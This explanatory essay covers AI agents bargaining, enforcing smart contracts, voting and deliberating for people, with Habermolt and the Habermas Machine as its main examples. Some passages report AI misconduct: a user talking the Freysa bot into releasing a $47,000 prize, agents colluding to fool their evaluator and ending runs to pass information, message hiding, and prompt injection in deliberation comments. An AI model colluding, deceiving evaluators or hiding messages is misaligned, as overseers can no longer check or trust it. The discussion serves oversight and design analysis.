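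Smart contracts can also link several deals so that either all of them happen or none does. In *Smart Contracting in Network Markets*, Duffie and Wang (2026) analyse a procedure in which each firm approves its own terms and no firm is bound until all have approved. In their model, firms agree immediately on efficient contracts. Duffie and Wang suggest using the procedure to assemble land, so that a developer doesn't buy nine houses and then fail to get the tenth. Hidden values would still limit the procedure, as they limit any bargaining procedure, so an owner could hold out by pretending to need a higher price than she does.

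### What the contract leaves out

A contract that forbids vans after eight may not specify what happens if a van arrives at half past seven and breaks down. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves such cases open, or when events make its terms impossible to meet. People usually settle these cases with a phone call, and a judge can decide the rest. A program enforcing the contract will deduct the fine unless somebody has written an exception.

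In the catering experiment, agents added clauses for exceptions only when the researchers prompted them to, although they could in principle think of many more exceptions than people do. In one very unpredictable environment, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. Strict enforcement makes missing exceptions more harmful, so a street might do better with small automatic payments and a human arbitrator for anything unusual.

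A smart contract can transfer £6 reliably, but it also needs a sensor or a witness to establish whether the van drove slowly. If the firm can interfere with the sensor, it can cheat without altering the contract.

It can also attack the household's agent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) cites a case from November 2024 in which a user persuaded an AI bot called Freysa to hand over a prize pool of $47,000. That was a public contest to see if anyone could do it, but a household's agent might face the same kind of persuasion without its owner knowing. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, but a contract that nobody can alter will carry out even a bad deal.

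Showing an agent's code can make such attacks easier. With a copy of the mother's agent, the firm could try a million messages overnight and send only the one that works. It is probably safer to reveal only a short program that governs one deal, rather than the whole agent, and to limit how much money the agent can commit. A delay before large payments would also help, although it gives the other side less certainty.

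### ARIA's Scaling Trust programme

ARIA is spending nearly £50 million to make commitments between agents secure. Its Scaling Trust programme is based on the idea that cryptography and secure hardware could let agents find each other, negotiate and check that promises are kept without going through a platform that sets the rules and sees everything. The programme funds open-source tools for this, along with basic research. Between December 2025 and February 2026, it paid for 14 short exploratory projects, including Marro's work on contracts and another on formally verified coordination between agents.

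The programme's main test will be the Arena, a site in the UK where AI agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run these organisations well, and others will earn rewards for finding their weaknesses. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a contract of up to £10 million to design and build the Arena. ARIA first planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027.

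Paying people to attack the agents is sensible, because a demonstration between cooperative partners is weak evidence of how a contract will hold up against a dishonest partner. ARIA's proposed scoring is more limited. It rewards agents for completing their tasks and following their users' security policies, but an agent could do well on both and still accept £1.20 from a firm that keeps £4.20.

The February 2026 version of the thesis also removed game theory from the core research agenda, although ARIA says it is still interested in it. The removal is a pity, because the commitment folk theorem implies that perfectly secure agents could still settle on a very bad bargain.

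### Promises that nobody can enforce

In the cases discussed so far, something outside the agents enforces their promises, whether hardware, a blockchain or a court. Governments are harder to hold to a promise because they control the courts and the police. Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that this is an important reason societies don't bargain their way to efficient policies.

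Suppose the council asks the residents to spend £10,000 on gates and sensors, and promises they can keep the vans' fees for ten years. Once the gates are working, the council can take the fees for itself. The residents expect this and refuse to pay for the gates, so everyone loses, including the council.

Letting the residents buy out the council's power doesn't solve the problem either. If they promise to compensate the council after it gives up control, they will have little reason to pay once it has. Acemoglu's point applies to any ruler who would have to surrender power now for a payment later.

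A smart contract could collect the fees and send them straight to the residents. But the council could remove the gates, and a national government could tax the payments or ban the software. Better agents would not prevent these actions. Elections and independent courts restrain governments to some extent, and a public contract would at least make a broken promise obvious to voters.

The same difficulty arises between countries. Suppose two countries both know that the stronger would have an 80% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the destruction by drawing lots with the same odds. But if the weaker country won the draw, the stronger one could invade anyway, and no contract between their agents would prevent that.

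### Cartels, threats and people outside the deal

Agents can also use reliable commitments to hurt other people. The two chemical companies described earlier each make 10 tonnes and earn £100 when their managers simply maximise profit. If they both cut production to 7.5 tonnes, the price rises from £40 to £45 and each earns £112.50. Such a cartel is normally unstable, because either company could secretly make 11.25 tonnes and earn about £127, and courts won't enforce the agreement.

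With readable programs, each company can commit to making 7.5 tonnes if the other's program is identical and 10 tonnes if it isn't. A company that switches to another program earns at most £100, so both stay in the cartel. Together they gain £25, while their customers, who used to benefit from the companies' inability to trust each other, lose £87.50 through higher prices and purchases they no longer make.

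Threats become more believable too. Suppose the firm threatens to send a van past the household at three in the morning unless it receives £5. The trip would cost the firm £2, and the household would pay up to £8 to avoid being woken. Ordinarily the household could ignore the threat, because the firm would only lose money by carrying it out. But if the firm's agent cannot back down, the household does better to pay. The household could commit its own agent never to pay, but if both sides commit before seeing the other's commitment, the firm's agent sends the van and both sides end up worse off.

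Even an honest agreement can harm people who have no part in it. The residents could pay the firm to send its vans down the next street, where they might do more damage. Secure hardware would make that agreement more reliable without giving the people on that street any say. They need a right to object and somebody to exercise it for them.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems colluding with each other. Some safety methods have one AI check another's work or argue against it, and these methods fail if the two cooperate. Their experiments suggest that letting such systems see more about each other could make collusion more likely. They also cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the reports they discuss, agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information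 for others. This behaviour may not have involved reading code, so keeping agents' code secret from each other would not necessarily prevent it.

ARIA accepts that teaching agents cryptography may help them "collude and cartelise against humans". It also lists the ability to hide messages inside innocent-looking ones as an advantage of AI. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see readable programs as an opportunity for oversight, because regulators can inspect them too. A government could require that competition authorities be able to read any large commercial contract before software enforces it. This would expose an explicit cartel, but agents that hide their messages could still coordinate outside the contract. Small agreements between households and delivery firms should be exempt, because they may contain private details, such as a child's asthma, that few parents would want officials to read.

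## Voting through representatives: what better agents change and what they cannot

Some decisions about the street bind every household, including those that voted against them. Suppose the residents must choose between banning the vans, charging them and letting them through free. The mother ranks the options in that order. The neighbour gets a lot of parcels and would like the money, so she puts charging first, free passage second and the ban last. The owner of the end house finds charging petty and prefers free passage, then a ban, then charging.

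Two of the three prefer a ban to charging, two prefer charging to free passage, and two prefer free passage to a ban. Whichever option wins, a majority would prefer another. This cycle remains even if the agents report all three rankings perfectly.

### Two theorems about voting

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn everyone's ranking of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and set three conditions:

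- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.

Arrow proved that if the number of people is finite, only a dictatorship meets all three conditions. In a dictatorship, the same person's preference between any two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

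Most real voting rules break the third condition. The Borda count, for example, gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. In the street example, every option gets three points, so the ban ties with charging. Without free passage as an option, the ban would beat charging by two votes to one.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. When people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, every such rule either sometimes lets someone get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking, or is a dictatorship, in which the winner is always one particular person's favourite among the options that can win.

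Both results still hold with better agents. Arrow's theorem already assumes that the voting rule has everyone's true ranking, and even a perfect agent can supply no more than that. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voter can sometimes get a better outcome by casting a false ballot, and an agent devoted to its principal will presumably cast one when that happens. Replacing rankings with scores or several rounds of haggling doesn't help either, because Gibbard's version covers any procedure that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible outcomes. Unless such a procedure is dictatorial, someone will sometimes have no strategy that is best whatever the others do.

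Both theorems allow good rules in special cases. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Nor does choosing the middle favourite when the options lie along a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from her favourite. Suppose three residents want the vans to leave by 5 p.m., 8 p.m. and 11 p.m., and the council picks the middle time. The parent who wants 5 p.m. gains nothing by demanding 11 a.m., because the middle time is still 8 p.m. If the council had averaged the times, as in the earlier example of the parent and the shift worker, her exaggeration would have moved the result closer to 5 p.m. Agents that know their principals well could help a council find out which of its decisions involve preferences of this kind.

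### How a clever vote can backfire

Suppose five voters use the Borda count to choose between A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two supporters of B rank A last | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| The three supporters of A also rank B last | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The two supporters of B can make B win by moving A to the bottom of their ballots. If the other three expect this, they can rank B last, and A wins again. But C, which nobody prefers to A or B, now has 5 points, one fewer than A. With three voters on each side, the same tactics would give every option 6 points, and a random tie-break would choose C a third of the time.

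In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that voters might be safe from such tactics if a successful false ballot were too hard to compute. They described a voting rule under which finding the winner is easy but working out whether one voter can change the result is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly once there are many candidates.

The difficulty of working out a false ballot was never much protection for the Borda count. Bartholdi and his co-authors gave a quick method for finding one under several common rules, including Borda. The voter puts her favourite first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who can take it without overtaking the favourite. Few people would bother, but an agent could do it for every election its principal votes in.

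Capable agents also weaken the protection that harder rules offer, because they would not need to solve every case. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and most real elections are much simpler. Agents are still limited by not knowing how others will vote. In the example, the two supporters of B need to know that A is ahead by only a point or so. Agents that talk to each other all day, or that can simulate the neighbours, may know this quite well. A council that collects ballots through agents therefore has a good reason to keep the ballots secret until everyone has voted.

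### When agents make the same mistake

Honest voting through agents has a different weakness, which depends more on whose votes the agents get wrong than on how many. Suppose 10,000 people vote between options A and B, and 5,200 favour A. Each agent has a 10% chance of voting for the wrong option, independently of the others. On average, A gets 4,680 votes from its own supporters and 480 from B's supporters, for a total of 5,160. The standard deviation is only 30 votes, so A fails to win a majority about once in 20 million elections.

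If the agents instead represent all of B's supporters correctly but get a tenth of A's supporters wrong, A receives 4,680 votes and loses by 640, even though the agents made only 520 mistakes, about half as many as before. Just over 200 mistakes are enough to defeat A if they all fall on its supporters. Knowing that agents are 95% accurate on average therefore helps little in predicting whether the side with more supporters will win.

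When one model represents everybody, its errors are likely to be one-sided because it has its own leanings. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models vote on policies on behalf of 100 imaginary Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. In one condition, the models predicted how each person would vote. In the other, they estimated how good each result would be for the person in the short and long term, and the researchers worked out the vote from these estimates.

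On 15 contested policies, giving more weight to long-term interests moved the votes towards the view the model gave when asked for its own. Agreement with the model's own view rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration to the United States rose from 59% to 92%. The votes of Republicans and people on low incomes shifted most, which is the kind of one-sided error that made A lose the election.

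Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on questions where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to almost 100%. But on all of these questions the models' default view matched the experts', so the experiment doesn't show whether the models judged the evidence well or just voted for what they already favoured. The voters were also invented, so there was no real person who could say whether a vote served her interests.

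Using models from several companies would help only if their leanings differed, and the default views in this experiment mostly leaned liberal. A council could check more directly by asking a random sample of principals how they would have voted, then comparing the error rates among supporters of each side. With 1,000 people, it could easily tell a 10% error rate on one side from none on the other.

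### Language models as proxy voters

The least risky use of a model in an election is to advise voters. Voting advice applications, which match people to parties through a questionnaire, mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) argues that a chatbot could reach a wider public, because people can tell it what they care about in their own words. Voters still cast their own ballots and can ignore bad advice, but biased advice to millions of people could change a result.

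Models can also predict opinions that people never gave. In the 2024 experiment reprinted in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, adding the models' predictions to a sample of volunteers' real answers gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone. This is useful for opinion polling, but the estimate can improve even if the models are wrong about individual volunteers.

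The most extensive test of proxy voting, *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), compared language models with people who had voted. It used surveys from three American presidential elections and from a participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend public money. The researchers gave the models a description of each voter, with details such as age, politics and favourite kinds of project, and asked for a ballot. They then compared the options in pairs and counted how often the model's ballot agreed with the voter's.

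The models matched 84.5% of choices in the American elections but only 5.7% in the Aarau vote. A presidential election offers two main candidates, and a voter's preference between them usually follows from her politics. Guessing which of many local projects someone will support is much harder. A conventional prediction program trained on the same facts did slightly better than the language models, which suggests that the surveys left out much of what people based their votes on.

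People were also far more consistent than the models. When voters marked their ballots in different formats, such as approving projects or dividing ten points among them, their preferences agreed 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for the models. Changing the ballot format could therefore change how a model votes for someone whose wishes have stayed the same.

Even so, the winning projects in Aarau were often the right ones, particularly under rules that represent people in proportion to their numbers. One such rule, called equal shares, gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget. Suppose ten residents have £1,000 to spend. Six want a playground that costs all of it, and four want a garden that costs £400. If the most popular project wins, the playground takes the whole budget. Under equal shares, each resident controls £100, so the four can pay for the garden, but the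 six have only £600 and can't afford the playground. They may still be able to afford some swings.

Equal shares and a related rule, Phragmén's, kept about 70% of the collective result when models replaced voters, roughly 32 percentage points more than the ordinary rule. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair rules protect an election from AI errors. They are probably right that fewer errors affect the result, but this is partly because the result depends less on who votes, which also makes good agents less necessary. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, and in Aarau 84% of the winners stayed the same even with 80% of the voters missing.

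The researchers also let models vote for people who seemed likely to abstain because they had little interest in politics, poor digital skills or little trust in institutions. Models restored more of the original result when they stood in for these people than for voters chosen at random. This is the most encouraging finding for using agents to help people who don't vote. But these people had all voted in Aarau, so the researchers could check the models' ballots against the real ones. People who actually abstain may want different things, and nobody in the study had asked a model to vote for them. The models were also small or are now old, and newer ones would probably match more ballots.

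### Asking voters for more

An agent that never gets bored can fill in a ballot that would exhaust its principal. The Schulze method, for example, asks each voter to rank every option. It then compares the options in pairs and uses the strength of each majority to settle any cycle. Suppose twelve households vote on the vans:

| Households | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ban | Charge | Free |
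| 4 | Charge | Free | Ban |
| 3 | Free | Ban | Charge |

The ban beats charging by 8 to 4, charging beats free passage by 9 to 3, and free passage beats the ban by 7 to 5. The Schulze method also counts indirect wins, and gives a chain of wins the strength of its weakest link. The ban beats free passage indirectly, through charging, with a strength of 8. Free passage beats the ban directly with a strength of only 7, so the ban ranks higher. The ban also ranks above charging, because its direct win has a strength of 8 and charging's indirect win, through free passage, has a strength of 7. The ban therefore wins.

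Habermolt uses the Schulze method to choose among statements that agents have written. The method suits this purpose because adding a near copy of an option doesn't help the original, whereas it can under the Borda count. Suppose only A and B are on the ballot, and three voters prefer A while two prefer B. One of B's supporters has her agent propose B2, which is B with a comma moved. If everybody ranks B2 just below B, the Borda count gives A 6 points, B 7 and B2 2, so B wins even though everybody voted honestly. Under the Schulze method A still wins, because it beats both B and B2 by three votes to two. The Schulze method is still open to other tactics, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies.

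Liquid democracy lets people choose, for each topic, whether to vote themselves or to hand their vote to somebody else, who may pass it on. The original voter can take it back at any time. If delegates can be software, the mother could vote on traffic herself, give her vote on schools to a teacher she trusts, and leave the drainage budget to an AI agent.

Delegation can make a group's decisions worse if too many votes end up in one place. Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each of them is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all hand their votes to an expert who is right 90% of the time, the group is right only 90% of the time, even though each person chose a better judge than herself. The same can happen when everyone has her own agent but all the agents run on one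 model. A published count of votes by model would at least show how concentrated the votes are.

Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care. Everyone gets the same number of credits, and casting $v$ votes on an issue costs $v^2$ of them. With 100 credits the mother could cast ten votes on traffic, or five votes on each of four issues. To see why the cost is a square, suppose an outcome is worth $u$ to her and she thinks each extra vote has a chance $k$ of deciding it. She chooses $v$ to maximise

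$$kuv - v^2,$$

which gives $v = ku/2$. If everyone has the same $k$, votes are proportional to how much people care, and the option with the greater total value wins. An ordinary vote can't do this, because somebody who barely minds counts as much as somebody whose child is ill.

An agent could help its principal spread her credits sensibly over forty issues. It could also predict which votes will be close and spend her credits on those. People with better forecasts would then have a larger $k$ in those votes, and more influence than the strength of their preferences justifies.

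Agents could also trade votes. Suppose one resident cares only about traffic and another only about the park. Each can buy ten votes on her own issue. If each agrees to spend 50 credits on traffic and 50 on the park, together they cast about 14 votes on each issue, so both gain at the expense of everyone who votes alone. As with collusion under the pivot mechanism, agents would find this easier to arrange than people do. Secret ballots help here too, provided voters cannot prove to each other how they voted.

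### Letting a model write the options

All these methods choose from a list somebody has drawn up, but the residents might prefer something that isn't on it, such as charging vans except when they carry medicine. *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, proposes a way to search through every statement anyone could write. It aims to describe a range of opinions fairly in a few statements, not to pick a winner.

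The procedure uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. For a discriminative query, the model must predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, given what she has written about her views. For a generative query, it must write a new statement that suits part of a group. The exact form of a generative query specifies a group and a number $r$, and the model must produce the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in that group is as high as possible.

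With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure therefore searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is best, adds it to the list, and sets aside the 20 people who rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, and so on.

Roughly, any group of 20 people who agree with each other earns a statement. The exact guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, is weaker. If 20 cyclists would all rate some statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them must end up with a statement that she rates 5 or more, but the other 19 might not.

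The proof concerns the first cyclist whom the procedure sets aside. Just before that round, all 20 cyclists were still waiting, so the model could have written the cyclists' statement. At least 20 of the people still waiting must therefore rate the statement it did write 5 or higher. The procedure then set aside the 20 people who liked that statement most, including her, so she rates it at least 5.

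The proof assumes the model answers both queries perfectly and can consider everyone's views at once. If it can consider only an eighth of the people at a time, any procedure with this guarantee may need a number of generative queries that grows exponentially with the population. This result, like Nisan and Segal's theorem about dividing up items, depends on preferences having no pattern. When opinions have more structure, a random sample of people is almost certain to be enough, and its size doesn't depend on the size of the population.

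Real models answer the two queries only approximately. When GPT-4o predicted how people had rated statements, without seeing those ratings, it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time. It was bad at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering program for that and had the model write the statements.

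In August 2024 the researchers tried the whole procedure on American opinion about abortion. One hundred people explained their views in writing, and the procedure produced five statements. Three supported a right to abortion, one opposed it, and the fifth expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 other people to rate the statements, and assigned 20 of them to each statement to make people's ratings of their assigned statements as high as possible.

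Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers instead gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it for five representative statements, the figure was 78. That is a small advantage, six people in a hundred, on a single question. The stronger reason to prefer the procedure is that people can check its result. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements, and adopting the model's list only if none of those statements reveals an overlooked group.

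In a sequel, *The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If 80 people share 160 words, each person controls two, so a group of 20 can claim a statement of 40 words. A small group can therefore get a short statement instead of none.

They also calculate how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings can be off by one point, the guarantee only limits the gap between a group's ratings of the statement it wanted and the ones its members got to two points. If the statements it writes attract only 80% of the support that the best possible ones would, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to be sure of representation. They prove that no procedure can do better against errors in the ratings. Unlike the limit in Arrow's theorem, this guarantee improves as models get better.

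Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and on an online discussion about improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky. It beat simpler methods on all four, usually by a clear margin. But GPT-4o did the scoring, because the people who wrote the comments never saw the results. The researchers used one prompt to build the lists and a different one to judge them, and the two prompts' ratings agreed rather weakly, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what people think. The researchers say the method should at most inform political decisions, not make them.

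Participants might also use prompt injection, for example by ending a comment with an instruction to ignore everyone else's comments. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tests such attacks on models that write consensus statements and finds that reasoning makes the models more resistant.

### Searching for a majority

Five statements may describe the street's opinions well, but the council can adopt only one policy on vans. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon describe an algorithm that searches for a text a majority would accept in place of the status quo.

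Each person starts as a coalition of one around her ideal text. In each round, the algorithm picks two coalitions and asks a language model for ten sentences that combine their texts. It converts every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how far apart the sentences are. It then proposes the candidate closest to the average of the two coalitions' texts, with the larger coalition counting for more. In the simplest version, a member joins the new coalition if the proposal is closer to her ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority.

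In simulations with sentences of up to 15 words about global warming, the best version found a majority in about five rounds. Finding a majority took 7.5 rounds when the model wrote only one compromise each time, and 42 with random sentences. The process sometimes never ended if members always compared texts strictly by distance and could leave a coalition only when enough of the others agreed.

These simulations show that the search can be quick, but they don't show that people would like the results. The language model also wrote the participants' ideal sentences, and distance between sentences is a crude measure of preference. For example, "allow vans after eight" and "allow no vans after eight" differ by one word, but the mother would accept only one of them.

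The algorithm also assumes that everyone reports their ideal text honestly. If larger coalitions pull the compromise towards their own ideals, a resident may gain by claiming a more extreme ideal than her real one, as the parent could when the council averaged the times. Briman and colleagues leave such tactics to future work.

Even when residents are honest, many texts may each have majority support over the status quo, and the search stops at the first one it finds. On the street with the circular rankings, a majority would accept a ban if the residents currently charge the vans, and free passage if they currently ban them. Whoever decides where the search begins and which coalitions it brings together first can therefore influence the result more than any single voter.

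## Deliberation by representatives of absent people

Suppose the residents vote on banning vans from the street after 8 p.m. The mother of the asthmatic child wants the ban, so her agent votes for it. If she had gone to a meeting first, she would have met an old man whose oxygen cylinders arrive by van, sometimes as late as nine. She would still have wanted a ban, but with an exception for medical deliveries. Her agent followed her instructions, but she would have changed them after talking to the man.

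Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before they decide. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research*, which follows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, describes people questioning claims, asking for reasons and revising their interpretations together. Unlike a vote, deliberation can change people's views and the list of options, for example when someone raises an exception nobody had thought of.

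### Why citizens' assemblies stay small

A citizens' assembly is a sample of the public that works through a contested question, often over several weekends, and recommends a policy. Low and Duys note that only a few dozen people can take part at once. Assemblies are expensive, and they would stay small even if they were free, because people have limited attention. In twelve hours of discussion, thirty people can speak for 24 minutes each, while three thousand would get 14 seconds. Splitting the three thousand into a hundred rooms would give each person 24 minutes again, but nobody would hear the reasons given in the other ninety-nine rooms.

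The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between participation, equality and the quality of discussion. An election gives millions of people an equal say but doesn't require them to discuss anything. An assembly gives a few people an equal say and a good discussion. Anyone can argue in an online forum, but the people with the most free time do most of the talking.

In AI-mediated deliberation, people take part themselves, and an AI drafts or summarises common positions. In AI-delegated deliberation, AI representatives take part for absent people, who can correct them later.

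Washington, D.C. has tried the first approach. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the city used a platform called DELiberationIO in a public session about its own use of AI. Users think about a topic alone, answer an AI's questions about it, see how other people's opinions are distributed, and then discuss follow-up questions that the AI writes. The team hopes to run conversations among 300 or more people.

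Three of its members, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), defend this approach against delegation in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They argue that AI should make it easier for people to take part without replacing human choice with machine judgment. This is a good reason to prefer mediation whenever people will turn up. But the mother has a child to put to bed when most meetings start, and a better-run meeting doesn't help her if she isn't there.

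### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground in small groups. It works in six steps:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might share.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how she would rank the drafts.
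4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings, using the Schulze method. The people then rank the best drafts themselves.
5. Each person criticises the statement that came first.
6. The system drafts and selects new statements that take the criticism into account, and the people rank those too.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process, unlike groups whose members only shared their opinions. The members of a group never spoke to each other, so anything that changed their minds was in writing.

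Those results come from small groups and a model that is now old. In 2026 the developers presented the machine as a possible way to ease Fishkin's trilemma, without claiming that it had done so. They suggest including a thousand residents by seating them at a hundred virtual tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. They haven't shown that this works. They worry that a statement a thousand people can endorse may have very little content, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected a thousand opinions fairly.

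The third step is a limited form of representation. The machine casts a predicted vote on each participant's behalf in a simulated election that she doesn't see, and this vote helps decide which drafts reach her. She keeps more control than someone whose agent votes for her, because she ranks the surviving drafts herself and can criticise the winner. But if the machine wrongly predicts that the mother would reject any ban with exceptions, a draft that exempts oxygen may lose the simulated election, and she can then ask for the exemption only if she thinks of it herself.

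### Habermolt

Habermolt, the public platform that Low and Duys helped build, lets an agent do all of the participant's work. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform operates and what happened when people used it.

An agent first interviews its user and records what it learns in its memory, a plain text document that it uses in every discussion. The user decides how often the agent looks for discussions to join. Each time, it reviews the open ones, joins those for which it judges that it has enough information about her, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without asking her. It is instructed not to hedge, but also to say so when the memory contains no clear answer. If the user sends it to a particular discussion instead, it interviews her about the topic first.

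The agents can read all the opinions in a discussion. An agent that finds an important position missing can propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. Discussions have no rounds and usually no fixed end, so an agent can add a statement weeks later. The platform puts the new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the other agents next review the discussion.

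Low and colleagues call the middle of each list an unbiased place to start a new statement, but when there are only a few statements, starting there can decide the result. For example, the three residents' preferences between a ban, charging and free passage form a cycle. If the platform puts a fourth statement second on all three of their lists, it beats each of the others by two votes to one. It would lead until the agents next looked, even if all three residents hated it. This is less likely with many statements, because at least one of them will usually be in the top half of most agents' lists and so beat the new one.

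By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 for a perfect match. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, and the 33 they wrote after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

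The obvious explanation is that an agent whose memory doesn't cover a topic gives the model's usual answer. Users who connected their own agents, presumably running on a wider range of models, got opinions just as similar (0.747). A longer memory didn't make opinions less similar either. This suggests asking people about the topic itself, though 33 opinions is a small sample, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

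The wording of the questions matters here too. Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards the ban if the agent asks how much she worries about children's mental health, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An agent that asked both questions would at least give her a chance to notice the conflict between her answers.

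### Bland consensus

Low and Duys compare Habermolt's voting to a popularity contest, which tends to produce bland statements that nobody objects to. To see whether another method would do better, they used ten methods to produce statements for each of ten discussions. Two language models judged, for each agent, whether the statement represented its user better than a baseline statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. They also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something like a draft law. The table shows five of the ten methods, with the GPT judge's score first and the Claude judge's second.

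| Method | Share of comparisons won against the baseline | Actionable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the majority's position (baseline) | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model writes it and has to be specific | 0.26, 0.87 | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Habermolt's own procedure | 0.62, 0.93 | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, counted another way | 0.57, 0.88 | 2.3, 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 options and the agents rank them | 0.24, 0.36 | 2.3, 1.8 |

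Habermolt's statements scored highest for representing people, but only about 2 for being actionable. A typical statement at that level is that AI systems should be transparent and accountable, with no mention of who must do what. Methods that separated writing statements from voting on them did worse, although Low and colleagues had expected trouble from letting the same agents do both, since an agent might write to win instead of to represent its user.

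Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both as representative and as actionable as possible. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because the judges scored the most actionable method differently. The GPT judge rated its specific statements far less representative, while the Claude judge rated them nearly as representative as Habermolt's and much more useful. The users could have settled the matter, but nobody asked them. Low and colleagues also suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it specific. That might work, but the agents would need to vote again, because they only approved the vague version.

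Agents may agree too easily whatever the voting rule. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted a policy on swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get some lasting disagreement, the researchers had to have the agents divide a budget between four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

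A council could similarly ask the residents' agents for a closing time and a list of exceptions, which would force them to reveal where their principals disagree. Agents for the whole street would probably endorse a general statement that deliveries should respect residents' health and convenience.

### Who corrects the agent

Habermolt's main safeguard is that users can correct everything their agents do. A user can edit her agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. Every week it emails her the one action by her agent that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent her.

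Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys point out that people have little reason to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything, and on Habermolt it usually didn't. They came to think that getting users to return was at least as hard as representing them or combining their views. People might check more often if the council were about to act on the result, though people also ignore many letters from real councils.

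Users made few corrections. Some toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others wanted the agent to mention a second position alongside the first. One couldn't understand what her agent had written and asked for simpler words. Sometimes the agent conceded the user's point in a new draft but kept the conclusion she objected to, and she gave up. These errors would be hard to find by counting votes, since an agent can take its principal's side on a question and still overstate the principal's case.

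Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it writes later. If the agent has misrepresented the mother in twenty discussions, she has to find and edit all twenty opinions herself, so the agents that write the most create the most work. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking her. A mistake should be corrected in the earlier opinions too, but if she has changed her mind, those opinions may have been accurate when the agent wrote them.

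### A mind that would have changed

Being able to correct her agent doesn't help the mother with the evening ban. When she checks what it said, she finds that it stated her opinion accurately. She has no reason to change that opinion, because the old man talked to her agent and not to her.

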